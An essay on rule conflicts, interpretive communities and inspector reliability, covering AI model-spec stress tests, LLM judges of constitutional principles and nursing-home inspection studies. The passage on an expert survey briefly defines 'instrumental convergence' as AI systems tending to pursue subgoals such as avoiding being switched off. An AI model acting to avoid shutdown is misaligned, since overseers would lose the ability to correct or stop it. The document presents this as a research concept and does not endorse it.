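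Most pairs of rules never apply to the same case. A rule about fire drills and a rule about the temperature of soup can be in the same code for decades without affecting the same decision. If a dispute involves five rules, only ten pairs matter. Counting pairs can also miss conflicts, because three rules can conflict even when no two of them do. A kitchen can obey any two of the instructions "clean the slicer before the oven", "clean the oven before the floor" and "clean the floor before the slicer", but it can't obey all three.

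Two rules can apply to the same event without conflicting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. If an incident falls under both laws, a developer can meet both deadlines by reporting to each state within 72 hours of discovering it, so a court would not have to choose between them. The deadlines would conflict if California prohibited developers from reporting before the fifteenth day.

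### Conflicting principles in AI model specifications

AI companies also write rules for how their models should behave, called model specifications, and use them in training. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for conflicts in these documents by giving models requests that set two values against each other.

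The researchers began with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values. For each pair, AI models wrote a request that made it hard to honor both values. The researchers also added versions in which the user leaned toward one value or the other. One request was for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The analysis used more than 300,000 of these scenarios and twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. An AI model scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement among the twelve models.

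At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, or more than seven in ten. Most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000. These rates are weak evidence about everyday use, because every scenario was built to force a choice. They also don't measure how clear any single document is, because the companies train their models on different documents.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Three AI judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided by majority vote whether each response complied. In the table, a response fails if the majority found it either non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column covers 1,000 scenarios.

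| Responses from the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | Scenarios where these models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All five passed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues treat a failure by all five models as a sign of a fault in the specification, and when they read such cases, they found direct conflicts between principles. For example, the specification requires models to assume users have good intentions, but it also restricts dangerous information. If a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, answering may break the safety restriction and refusing may break the requirement to assume good intentions. Each principle clearly favors one response, but the specification does not settle how much weight each has in that case.

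Still, at least one response passed in about 99% of the random scenarios and 95% of those with strong disagreement. Even when the researchers deliberately set values against each other, the specification usually allowed some response, and often several. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defense, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some offered other safety advice and some didn't, but the judges passed all five responses. In such cases the specification is underdeterminate even though it contains no conflict.

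The judges often disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, compared with the 51% to 54% expected by chance given how often each judge flagged responses. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42.

Much of this disagreement came from different readings of the same principle. One parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied it. The o3 judge passed the response because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it on the grounds that leaving out two well-established theories itself violated factual accuracy.

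## Shared concepts among the people who apply a rule

The AI judges that disagreed about the homeschool curriculum were applying the same requirement of factual accuracy. One explanation for such disagreements is that a text constrains only readers who already share training, examples and purposes. Two chefs from the same kitchen will probably agree on whether a shelf has "adequate spacing" between foods, while a chef and an accountant may not, although both know what the words mean. Legal scholars call a group of readers with this shared background an interpretive community.

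The law professor Kenneth Abraham goes further in *Three Fallacies of Interpretation* (1981). He argues that a text seems plain because readers have learned the same way of reading it, whereas people usually assume that readers agree because the text is plain. On this view, vagueness is just the absence of agreement, and Hart's word "vehicle" has no core meaning of its own. Readers agree that the park rule bars cars because they can't easily imagine a purpose for the rule that would let cars in. Context doesn't remove the need for shared habits of reading, because readers have to interpret the context too.

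Every rule probably depends on shared concepts, but consistency depends on how many of the people who apply or obey the rule share them. Even a speed limit sign that reads "70" requires training in numerals and units, but almost every driver has that training. Far fewer people could say whether a company's governance is "appropriate".

### Fiss and Fish on what constrains a judge

Owen Fiss, a Yale law professor, used the idea of an interpretive community in 1982 to answer critics who thought judges could read whatever they liked into the Constitution. He argued that "disciplining rules" constrain a judge. These professional norms determine which materials count (words, history, intention, consequences) and how much weight each deserves. The people who accept the norms as binding form the interpretive community, and a judge who follows them decides impersonally.

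Fiss called such a decision objective, but an objective decision can still be wrong. *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld racial segregation, and *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which rejected it in schools, might both be objective, though only *Brown* was right. Fiss also thought that law differs from literature because a hierarchy of courts can end disputes that would otherwise split the community. He wrote that the judge "speaks with the authority of the Pope," a line quoted by the legal scholar Sanford Levinson.

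The literary theorist Stanley Fish replied in *Fish v. Fiss* (1984) that disciplining rules are texts too, so judges have to interpret them before they can follow them. Fish imagined a coach who tells a novice basketball player to take only good shots and, when asked, defines a good shot as one from close to the basket with no defender in the way. In the last seconds of a game, with the team one point behind, the novice is surrounded by defenders and holds the ball until time runs out, because no shot meets the definition. The coach can add an exception for the final seconds, but the novice will misapply it in some situation the coach didn't mention. Experienced players don't need these exceptions spelled out, because they have learned to see which shots are good.

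Fish had earlier shown how strongly training affects what readers see. Religion & Liberty Online's *The school of fish* recounts how he left a list of literary theorists' names on a classroom board and told his students it was an old poem, which they eagerly interpreted. Students with the same training can therefore agree on a meaning that the writer of a text never intended.

Fish's argument shows that a list of rules cannot create agreement among people who don't know the practice, but the rules can still be useful to people who do. For example, the instruction to shoot when the team is behind can help a trained player who hesitates in the final seconds. Mautner (2007), in *Colloquium on Owen Fiss' "Objectivity and Interpretation"*, agrees with Fish that judges work mostly by habit, but also agrees with Fiss that they sometimes stop and consciously weigh their profession's norms.

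Mautner's own objection is more damaging to the hope that a community will make law determinate. A group of Orthodox Jews in Israel gave a television interview, then learned that it would air on the Sabbath and asked a court to stop the broadcast. One judge might sincerely give priority to freedom of speech and another to freedom of religion, even if both had the same training and followed the same professional norms. A shared culture rules out many ways of deciding a case, such as tossing a coin, but it can contain conflicting values that leave the case underdeterminate.

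### How a group comes to read alike

Law students spend much of their first year on the same basic cases. Abraham observes that a judge with this training sees an offer, an acceptance and a set of conditions in a contract dispute, or notices that one of them is missing. Judges who have learned to divide up the facts in the same way have less to disagree about. Directors of Australian nursing homes also received training, which can have the same effect outside law schools.

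Terms of art narrow the choices further. In everyday English "consideration" means thoughtfulness, but in contract law it means what one side gives in return for the other's promise. A lawyer who reads the word in a contract case doesn't have to choose between the two meanings. Such terms work only for readers who recognize them, and someone without training in the field may not notice that a familiar word has a special meaning.

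Members of a group also correct one another. Abraham writes that when one reader gives a deviant reading of a text everyone else finds clear, the others talk the reader out of it, change their own minds, or dismiss the reader as unreasonable. Judges face this pressure when they publish reasons that other lawyers will examine, and precedent passes the accepted readings on to later cases. The group's norms are mostly unwritten, so newcomers learn them by taking part.

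Julia Black, a professor at the London School of Economics, applied these ideas to regulators and firms in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008). She argues that nobody can tell how certain a rule is from its wording alone. Certainty depends on whether regulators, firms and any tribunal that hears disputes share an understanding of what the rule means. Precise wording helps them reach that understanding, but only up to a point, because very detailed rules create more gaps and inconsistencies to argue about.

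Britain's former financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), required firms to treat customers fairly. The requirement is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and firms could have read it in many ways. The FSA set six goals, examined how firms designed and sold their products, and published case studies of good and poor practice. The case studies gave firms and supervisors common examples to reason from.

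A closer community grew up around AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. AIM's rules often stated only broad principles. Each company had to keep a "nominated adviser", who explained what the rules required, such as which corporate governance systems were "appropriate". Advisers, companies and the exchange developed common expectations through repeated dealings. For example, the rules did not state what proportion of its shares a new company had to make available to the public, but insiders knew the exchange expected at least 10%.

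### The cost to outsiders

A foreign company that read AIM's rules carefully would not have found the 10% figure. It might have planned to offer 8% and learned of the problem only from its adviser. Officials can apply an unwritten rule with complete consistency even when outsiders have no fair notice of it.

The problem is worse when one group writes the rules and another has to obey them. Black says regulators tend to read a rule by its purpose and may not feel bound by earlier decisions, while lawyers are trained in stricter methods. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and took £9.96 million in profits over a bond-trading strategy that broke no specific rule. The FSA relied on two broad principles, which required firms to take due care and organize their business responsibly. Black treats the case as showing an advantage of principles, because they covered a strategy nobody had foreseen.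 But a firm whose idea of due care differs from the regulator's may find this out only when it is fined.

A community's shared reading may also favor its more powerful members. Black's earlier article *Regulatory conversations* (2002) discusses the claim that language carries the values of particular social groups. *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) describes a theory that firms respond to unclear law by setting up formal compliance structures that reflect their managers' values, and that legal officials then defer to the firms' idea of compliance. Regulator and firm would then agree on what counts as compliance, but their agreement could defeat the regulation's purpose.

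International law has faced a similar charge. *The Determinability of Law* (Hernandez, 2015) describes international lawyers as a community whose conventions control the form of an acceptable argument. The legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi holds that lawyers can justify any course of action in that form. He attributes any consistency in their decisions to a structural bias in their institutions, which they mistake for neutral law.

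Defenders of interpretive communities can reply that the remedy is to publish the shared understanding, since removing it would only make officials less consistent. AIM restated its rules in 2007 and made some of the implicit understandings explicit. The FSA approved guidance written by industry groups and described it as a "shield" and not a "sword", meaning that a firm could use following the guidance as a defense, but departing from it did not count against the firm. Such guidance gives a newcomer at least one safe way to comply.

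However, publication can create new confusion. The FSA explained its expectations in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff searched each new speech for hints of a change. Publication also does little for people who understand the accepted reading and think it unjust.

### Disagreement among AI judges

AI developers face the same problem when they write principles for their models. In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and compares responses using a list of written principles, and developers then use its judgments as training signals. If two models apply a principle differently, their judgments will train a new model toward different behavior.

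*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models and rephrased each as a requirement, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied. The researchers tested all 56 principles on 1,000 conversations, and the five most disputed ones on 5,000.

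They measured disagreement as entropy, which is zero when all judges agree and highest when they split evenly. If a share p of the judges find that a response complies, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose four of the five judges pass a response and one fails it. Then p is 0.8, and H = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72. A single dissenter raises entropy most of the way to its maximum of 1.

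| Split among five judges | Entropy | Pairs of judges who agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 3 to 2 | 0.97 | 40% |

For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the principle that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85%. The rephrasing may explain part of this. Anthropic wrote the original principles for choosing the better of two responses, and a judge can usually pick one. A soup recipe expresses no desire about humanity, so one judge might pass it as harmless and another might fail it for not expressing one.

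He and colleagues then told all five judges to use the same method of interpretation. They tried twelve methods adapted from legal canons, including a narrow reading that kept to the text and a broad one that followed its purpose. For each of the five most disputed principles, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, without a prescribed method. Many of the methods reduced disagreement about whether a response made unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it for the principle about humanity's benefit.

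The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. An AI model proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected versions that lowered entropy and that most of their seven human reviewers did not find substantially different in meaning. Here the "interpreters" were a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, prompted to use each of the twelve methods in turn. The table gives average entropy over 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

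| Original: the response must... | Revised: the response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect privacy, property and similar rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
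| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Small changes in wording produced large improvements. The average would be 0.413 if one of the twelve readings differed from the other eleven in every conversation, and 0.033 if that happened in about 8% of conversations and all twelve agreed in the rest.

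In three of the five cases, though, the revision turned a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. A soup recipe does not oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the first original rule, but it clearly satisfies the revision. The revised rule is easier to apply partly because it requires less. Most of the reviewers thought the meaning had not changed substantially, but a developer who wanted models to speak out against torture would no longer have a rule that requires it.

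Models that agree, like inspectors who agree, can still be wrong, since models trained on similar text may all make the same mistake. He and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriting method does not guarantee that a rewritten rule will mean what its author intended. They also leave open whether the method would work with several different judge models, which is closer to a regulator and a developer using different systems.

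### Whether language models read as people do

Some judges have consulted language models about the meaning of legal words. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT and other chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from such a wide range of writing. If he is right, a model might serve as a readily available substitute for an interpretive community of ordinary readers.

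*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 138 invented insurance disputes. It asked 15 models about each dispute in nine phrasings, including one that reversed the order of "yes or no" and one that asked whether the person was *not* covered. A model reached the same conclusion under all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the basic yes-or-no question, so they were probably not responding to the facts.

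GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, did better, reaching the same conclusion under at least eight phrasings in 68 of the 138 disputes. Some phrasings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the reader disagrees that someone is not covered. But even without the four most troublesome phrasings, models were unanimous only a third of the time.

The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 American volunteers. GPT-4's best result matched the human majority in 83% of disputes, while always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%. The 83% slightly overstates the agreement, because the researchers used the human answers to set the model's cutoff between "covered" and "not covered". In one dispute, a bathtub full of paint cracked and the paint damaged a house. GPT-4's output strongly favored coverage under a clause about escaping water, but only 17% of the volunteers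 thought the damage was covered.

Purushothama and colleagues report that the legal scholar Jonathan Choi also found models to be considerably sensitive to wording when he generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions. A litigant could exploit this by rephrasing a question until a model gave the desired answer.

Most of the models in these experiments were small or are now old. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes further experiments in which leading commercial models were less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones. The leading models' answers correlated somewhat with people's, though they still sometimes answered yes-or-no questions implausibly. Instability may therefore keep shrinking as models improve.

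A model that interprets a rule consistently would still have to interpret it as the relevant people do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that earlier researchers had run on law students and professional judges. Like the students, the model was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy for a party. The professional judges showed the opposite pattern, and prompting did not make the model decide more like them. The model arguably followed the law more faithfully than the judges did, but a lawyer who used it to predict a judge's decision would have done badly.

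*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a different concern, that a model may give a single answer where people reasonably disagree. If thirty people split evenly on whether something counts as "landscaping" under a contract, the split is evidence that the contract is unclear, and a model that answers with a confident yes hides that evidence. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, add that private interests shape these models. A company could retrain its model and so change the meaning it reports for a word, even if people still used the word the same way.

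### Whether AI safety has an interpretive community

By Black's test, AI safety requirements will be certain only if developers, outside testers and officials understand the terms in them the same way. A community with that shared understanding partly exists. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), written by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, included a glossary. Developers' safety frameworks use many of the same words, such as "threshold" and "elicitation".

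Government testers have also begun to work on shared cases. In November 2024 the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore announced that they had jointly tested a Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, hallucinations and use of several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. Testers correct one another's habits by finding such differences together. But it is easier to score these subjects than to judge whether a model gives a novice "serious help" with a biological weapon, so the exercise is only modest evidence that testers agree about dangerous abilities.

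The vocabulary is much less common among AI experts more widely. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the basic AI safety idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts who worried least were the least familiar with such concepts. The survey suggests that a safety specialist and another AI researcher may not start from the same concepts when a requirement mentions "loss of control". It does not show that experts would apply a capability threshold differently, since a tester can measure help with a weapon without knowing the term "instrumental convergence".

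The wording of safety principles is another reason for doubt. The AI models that He and colleagues used as interpreters disagreed most about principles such as minimizing threats to humanity, showing caution and preferring human control. People might agree more, but caution and human control are central aims of AI safety, and the field has few decided cases that show what they require. Testing institutes could build up such cases by publishing borderline results and the reasons for them, as the FSA did with examples of fair and unfair treatment. Developers would have to let them publish enough detail for outsiders to learn from, which is difficult when the details concern weapons.

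## Simple and complex activities, and the evidence from inspections

Trained readers agree more easily about some activities than others. Two inspectors deciding whether a nursing home respects its residents' dignity need far more shared background to agree than two police officers checking a car's speed with a radar gun. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, argues that when an activity is complex, replacing a broad term like "dignity" with a list of specific things to check can make officials less consistent. His main evidence comes from nursing homes.

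### When precise rules give certainty

Braithwaite argues in *Rules and principles* (2002) that precise rules give more certainty than broad principles (standards, in Kaplow's sense) when the conduct is simple and stable and involves little money, as with parking. Principles may give more certainty when the conduct is complex, changing and lucrative, as with corporate tax planning. People who advise governments to start AI regulation with principles make a similar argument.

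One reason is that precise rules cover only the cases their drafters thought of, and a varied activity produces many others. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, a review of the research, gives the example of negligence. The duty to take reasonable care covers millions of possible acts with little in common, so nobody could list them all in advance. An official who meets an unlisted act has to stretch the nearest rule to cover it or leave it alone, and two officials may choose differently.

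Precise terms also go out of date. The review cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who reported in 1995 that the US Environmental Protection Agency took over eighteen months to prepare a rule, six more to collect public comments, and another sixteen to analyze them and issue the rule. An industry can change its equipment in that time. If a rule requires nursing homes to keep medical records "in a locked cabinet" and a home keeps them on a computer, an inspector has to decide whether a password satisfies the rule.

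When a lot of money is at stake, people also arrange their affairs to satisfy a rule's words while defeating its purpose. Suppose a country taxes the profit on shares at a lower rate if the owner has held them for a year. An investor who wants to sell after three months can sign a contract that fixes today's price but hands over the shares nine months later. The rule's wording allows the lower rate, even though the investor bears almost none of the risk of owning the shares during those nine months. If lawmakers ban fixed-price contracts, the investor's advisers will look for a contract whose price can move by a cent. Braithwaite, whom the review quotes, compares the resulting accumulation of rules to "sign posts" that show a "legal entrepreneur" what to steer around.

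Engineered compliance reduces a rule's validity before it reduces its reliability. Two officials who read the one-year rule literally would both allow the lower rate, so they would agree on a bad result. They start to disagree when one of them considers the rule's purpose rather than just the paperwork, or when lawmakers have added so many fixes that some of them conflict. Braithwaite adds that this uncertainty is worse for people who can't afford sophisticated legal advice, because they can't understand such complicated law.

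His remedy for tax, proposed in *Making tax law more certain* (2003), is to keep precise rules but let broad principles override them. The legislature would make the principles binding, including one against tax avoidance, and then write perhaps a dozen sets of rules as worked examples for the most common transactions. An ordinary taxpayer could follow the nearest example, while the investor with the fixed-price contract would probably lose.

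This ranking helps only if officials agree on what counts as avoidance. Braithwaite therefore also wants judges, tax practitioners and the public to develop shared sensibilities about the principles, which is close to Black's point about shared understanding. According to the UK review, companies with large sums at stake will dispute the meaning of a principle as readily as they look for gaps in a rule, so neither principles nor rules are likely to work alone.

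A rule that lawyers find certain can still surprise the people it governs. Raban (2010), in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, illustrates this with a 1968 California case. A contractor had agreed to replace the cover of a company's steam turbine, under a contract with a clause requiring the contractor to pay for any injury to property. A piece of metal fell and damaged the turbine. The contractor offered evidence that both sides had meant the clause to cover only third parties' property.

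The traditional rule excludes such evidence when a contract's words are clear, which makes the result easy for a lawyer to predict. The court adopted a vaguer test, which admits the evidence if the words could reasonably have the other meaning. If both sides did share that understanding, the vaguer test gave them what they expected. Defenders of the traditional rule accept that this sometimes happens, but think literal enforcement is more predictable overall.

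### The costs of precision

The legal scholar Colin Diver identified three qualities of a well-drafted rule, and *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) uses them to discuss nursing homes. A rule is transparent if different readers understand it the same way. It is congruent if it requires only what serves its purpose. It is simple if it is short and free of internal conflicts and convoluted wording. Improving one of these qualities often makes another worse, as three possible rules for a nursing home bedroom show.

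| Rule | Transparent? | Congruent? | Simple? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the room comfortable. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the room at 22°C. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keep the room at 22°C, with two pages of exceptions for fevers, heat waves and residents' wishes. | Mostly | Mostly | No |

The second rule would require a home to heat a room even if the person sleeping there likes it cold. John and Valerie Braithwaite doubt that any wording can achieve all three qualities in a field like this one. They would leave the wording vague and seek agreement through the way inspectors gather and discuss evidence.

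A worked example shows why Kaplow thought the choice depends on how often officials apply a norm. Lawmakers pay most of the cost of a precise rule once, when they write it, while a standard requires someone to work out its content in every case. Suppose a rule costs $1,000,000 to write and $100 to apply, and a standard costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 to apply. If officials apply the norm n times, the rule is cheaper when

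1,000,000 + 100n < 100,000 + 1,000n

which is true when n is greater than 1,000. Detailed rules therefore suit acts that are frequent and similar, such as driving on a highway. Standards suit acts that are rare or varied, because most of the situations a careful drafter would have to study will never happen.

Kaplow's calculation may not justify detailed rules for nursing homes, even though officials inspect them often. It treats the cost of applying a rule as fixed, which is doubtful when an inspector has to apply a thousand rules in one visit. It also assumes that lawmakers and adjudicators would give a norm the same content. If lawmakers know much less in advance than an inspector can see on the spot, a rule that costs less may also have worse content.

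### Thirty-one standards in Australia

In 1987, after a series of scandals and two parliamentary inquiries, Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes. The federal and state governments had negotiated them with the industry, professional bodies, unions and consumer groups. One standard required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a "homelike environment". Critics called them "motherhood statements", and Braithwaite and Braithwaite agreed at the time. When they began comparing nursing home regulation in several countries that year, they told American regulators that Australia still had a lot of work to do on detailed guidelines.

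They then measured how consistently inspectors applied the standards in a sample of about 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A government team of two or three inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. A separate rater, a senior nurse, inspected the home during the same visit without discussing the standards with the team. Each side rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before seeing the other's ratings.

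The two sides' total scores for the homes correlated at 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes. After they discussed their reasons, these figures rose to 0.96 and 94%. Their disagreements came about as often from differences in the information they had collected as from differences in how they read the standards.

The raters had instructions to lean toward homes with problems, and the average home in the sample met only 18 of the 31 standards. This matters because high agreement would mean little if almost every home had passed, which is the problem that kappa corrects for. The two sides also agreed about failures as often as about passes.

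The total scores may still hide some disagreement. If the team fails a home on privacy and the rater fails it on food, their totals are the same. A team and a rater who agree on each standard 88% of the time will differ on about four of the 31 standards in a typical home, and a manager who read both reports would notice.

### A thousand regulations in the United States

American regulators had spent decades making their standards narrower. When a nursing home failed a broad standard that a similar home had passed, the industry complained of inconsistency and asked for tighter wording. Consumer groups also wanted this because they thought nobody could enforce a vague standard, and lawyers and scientists agreed. Regulators split broad standards into narrower ones, which they might later split again. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards. A reform that year reduced them to 357,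 but a 1987 law added many more, and the states had their own. Inspectors in most states had to check compliance with over a thousand regulations.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite collected three American studies in which two teams inspected the same homes. Each study compared the violations, called deficiencies, that the teams cited.

| Study | Homes | Time between visits | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
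| Wisconsin, 1982 | 20 | About 30 days on average | Both teams cited 8% of all deficiencies |
| New York and Massachusetts, 1985 | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of all deficiencies |
| Tennessee, 1987 | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first team had cited |

To find out why agreement was so low, the Braithwaites observed 44 American inspections between 1988 and 1993. No inspector could keep a thousand regulations in mind. Inspectors in some states had forgotten certain regulations and never cited them. One Midwestern inspector estimated that inspectors used 10% of the state's regulations repeatedly and never used most of the others. An administrator told them that the results depended on who was on the team, since a nurse would find nursing deficiencies and a pharmacist would find pharmacy ones.

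Inspectors usually decided that something was wrong and then searched for a regulation number to cite it under. Tying a resident to a chair without good reason might break separate rules about restraints, doctors' orders, residents' choices and freedom of movement. A team might cite one of these and mark the rest as "met" without discussing them. Citing the same rule as last time created a repeat violation, while citing a different one might carry no real penalty. Lawmakers had added specific rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but the long list gave inspectors more rules to choose from.

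The time available also affected the results. At one home, the problems with food were so serious that the team could not investigate them before its deadline. It marked all the dietary standards as "met" and arranged for a dietitian to visit two weeks later. The dietitian found that the home had failed many of the standards.

Precise instructions for collecting evidence caused similar trouble. Residents grew tired before the end of a long questionnaire, so interviewers skipped the later questions or made up the answers. Until 1990, inspectors had to select residents at random, but some cheated by adding a resident who looked neglected, and others by picking one with several medical problems to save time. In New York, an inspector who was supposed to judge a bedsore from the resident's chart watched the treatment instead and saw that it was inadequate. The evaluators recorded this as a departure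 from the protocol.

Managers also learned what inspectors counted, so if inspectors recorded attendance at activities, staff wheeled in sleeping residents. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes a home that regulators had ordered to write goals into its residents' care plans. The staff chose goals that residents could hardly miss, such as not putting food in a purse on three days out of seven. An inspector who reads only the paperwork will pass such a home, while one who watches the care may fail it. Compliance staged for inspectors can therefore reduce reliability even when the rule is clear.

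Inspectors can also apply a precise rule differently when following it would do harm. Illinois regulations prohibited a man and a woman in adjoining rooms from sharing a toilet. An inspector in Chicago found two residents whose rooms broke this rule, but neither could use the toilet and moving would have upset them. The inspector ignored the violation and warned the managers that another inspector might cite it. The volunteers in Flanagan and colleagues' experiments split over the same conflict between a rule's words and its purpose.

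Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards one at a time. They listed the evidence for and against each rating and had to explain the ratings to the home's managers, so they noticed when they had not collected enough information. For many standards, they asked residents for their views. Two homes in the same chain could therefore serve exactly the same food and receive different ratings. The chain's manager might complain, but the Braithwaites saw no inconsistency if residents liked the food in one home and disliked it in the other. Inspectors can agree on whether residents are satisfied with the food even though they will never agree on what food is nice.

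### Whether the comparison is fair

The American percentages leave out every regulation that neither team cited, while the Australian ones include standards that both sides rated as "met". The table below shows how much this difference can matter. The left-hand column is an invented case where each team cites 20 regulations out of 1,000. The right-hand column approximates the Australian results. Each side fails the home on 13 of 31 standards, the sample average, and the two sides disagree on four.

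| | 1,000 regulations | 31 standards |
|---|---|---|
| Both cite | 5 | 11 |
| Only one cites | 30 | 4 |
| Neither cites | 965 | 16 |
| Percent agreement | 97% | 87% |
| Share of citations that both make | 14% | 73% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.74 |

The long code looks better on percent agreement but much worse on the other two measures. The fairest Australian figure to compare with the American ones is therefore about 73%, not 88%. That is about 15 percentage points above the best American result of 58%, instead of 30.

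The American studies also measured agreement differently. In Tennessee, the second team cited about twice as many deficiencies as the first. If the first team cited 100 and the second cited 200, with 25 in common, both teams cited only 25 out of 275, or 9%, which is about as poor as the Wisconsin result. In New York and Massachusetts, the independent teams found 84% of the deficiencies that the state teams had cited, compared with 25% in Tennessee. Agreement thus varied widely among states that all had long codes, so something other than the number of regulations must have mattered too.

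Timing may explain part of the variation, since the two teams agreed most when they visited together, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Homes tend to correct problems after an inspection, so the second team should have found fewer, but in both Wisconsin and Tennessee it found more. A government memorandum on the Wisconsin visits concluded that most of the problems found in the second inspection already existed during the first.

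Some of the disagreement may also have been about labels. If both teams noticed the same dirty bandage but cited it under different numbers, the studies would count two mismatched deficiencies. The Braithwaites accept that a longer list creates more ways to misclassify a problem, but reply that this is a flaw in the list's design and doesn't help a home that is treated inconsistently. Their reply is fair when the number affects the penalty, but less so when either number would lead to the same order to change the bandage.

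A larger difficulty is that the two countries differed in more than the length of their codes. In Australia, 93% of directors of nursing, who run the homes, had taken a course on the standards. When 410 of them rated their own homes soon after an inspection, they agreed with the inspectors on 92% of ratings. The groups affected by the standards had also helped negotiate them. Australia had built what Black would call a shared understanding, which may explain the agreement better than the short list of standards does.

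The pattern within Australia supports this explanation. The study compared inspectors from the same state, but the Braithwaites suspected from their fieldwork that ratings differed seriously between states, even though all the states used the same 31 standards. If they were right, a short list was not enough to produce agreement without common training.

The best evidence that the length of a list matters in its own right comes from the United States. Before the 1982 study, the Wisconsin researchers had asked five pairs of nursing home professionals to rate nine homes on 11 criteria. The ratings had a reliability coefficient of 0.78, so Americans could rate nursing homes fairly consistently with a short list. But the sample was small, and the raters were testing a research tool rather than enforcing the law.

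Australian inspectors were also consistent partly because they looked less closely. One standard required homes to help residents keep control of their money. Inspectors asked a staff member to explain the system, looked at some documents and asked residents about any problems. Two teams that did this would usually agree, but a full audit might have revealed fraud that both had missed. American inspectors checked medication systematically and often found error rates of 10% or more, which Australian inspectors failed to uncover. The Braithwaites recommended that Australia adopt some of these American checks, even though they thought its inspections were better overall.

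### Care homes and restaurants

A British study gives some support to shorter lists. As Braithwaite and Braithwaite report, Ian Gibbs and Ian Sinclair tested a checklist in 48 residential care homes in 1991, with two inspections four weeks apart. The reliability coefficient was 0.38 for the whole checklist and 0.67 after they removed the less reliable items. These figures overstate the improvement, because some items will seem reliable by luck in any one study. Removing items that inspectors disagree about can also remove the ones that matter most to residents.

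Restaurant inspections provide stronger evidence, at least about how inspectors work together. In the King County trial, Ho randomly assigned half of the food inspectors to make joint visits one day a week for sixteen weeks. He examined more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors from both groups carried out alone. The inspectors assigned to joint visits found 17% to 19% more violations than the others, and their results appeared to vary less from one inspector to another.

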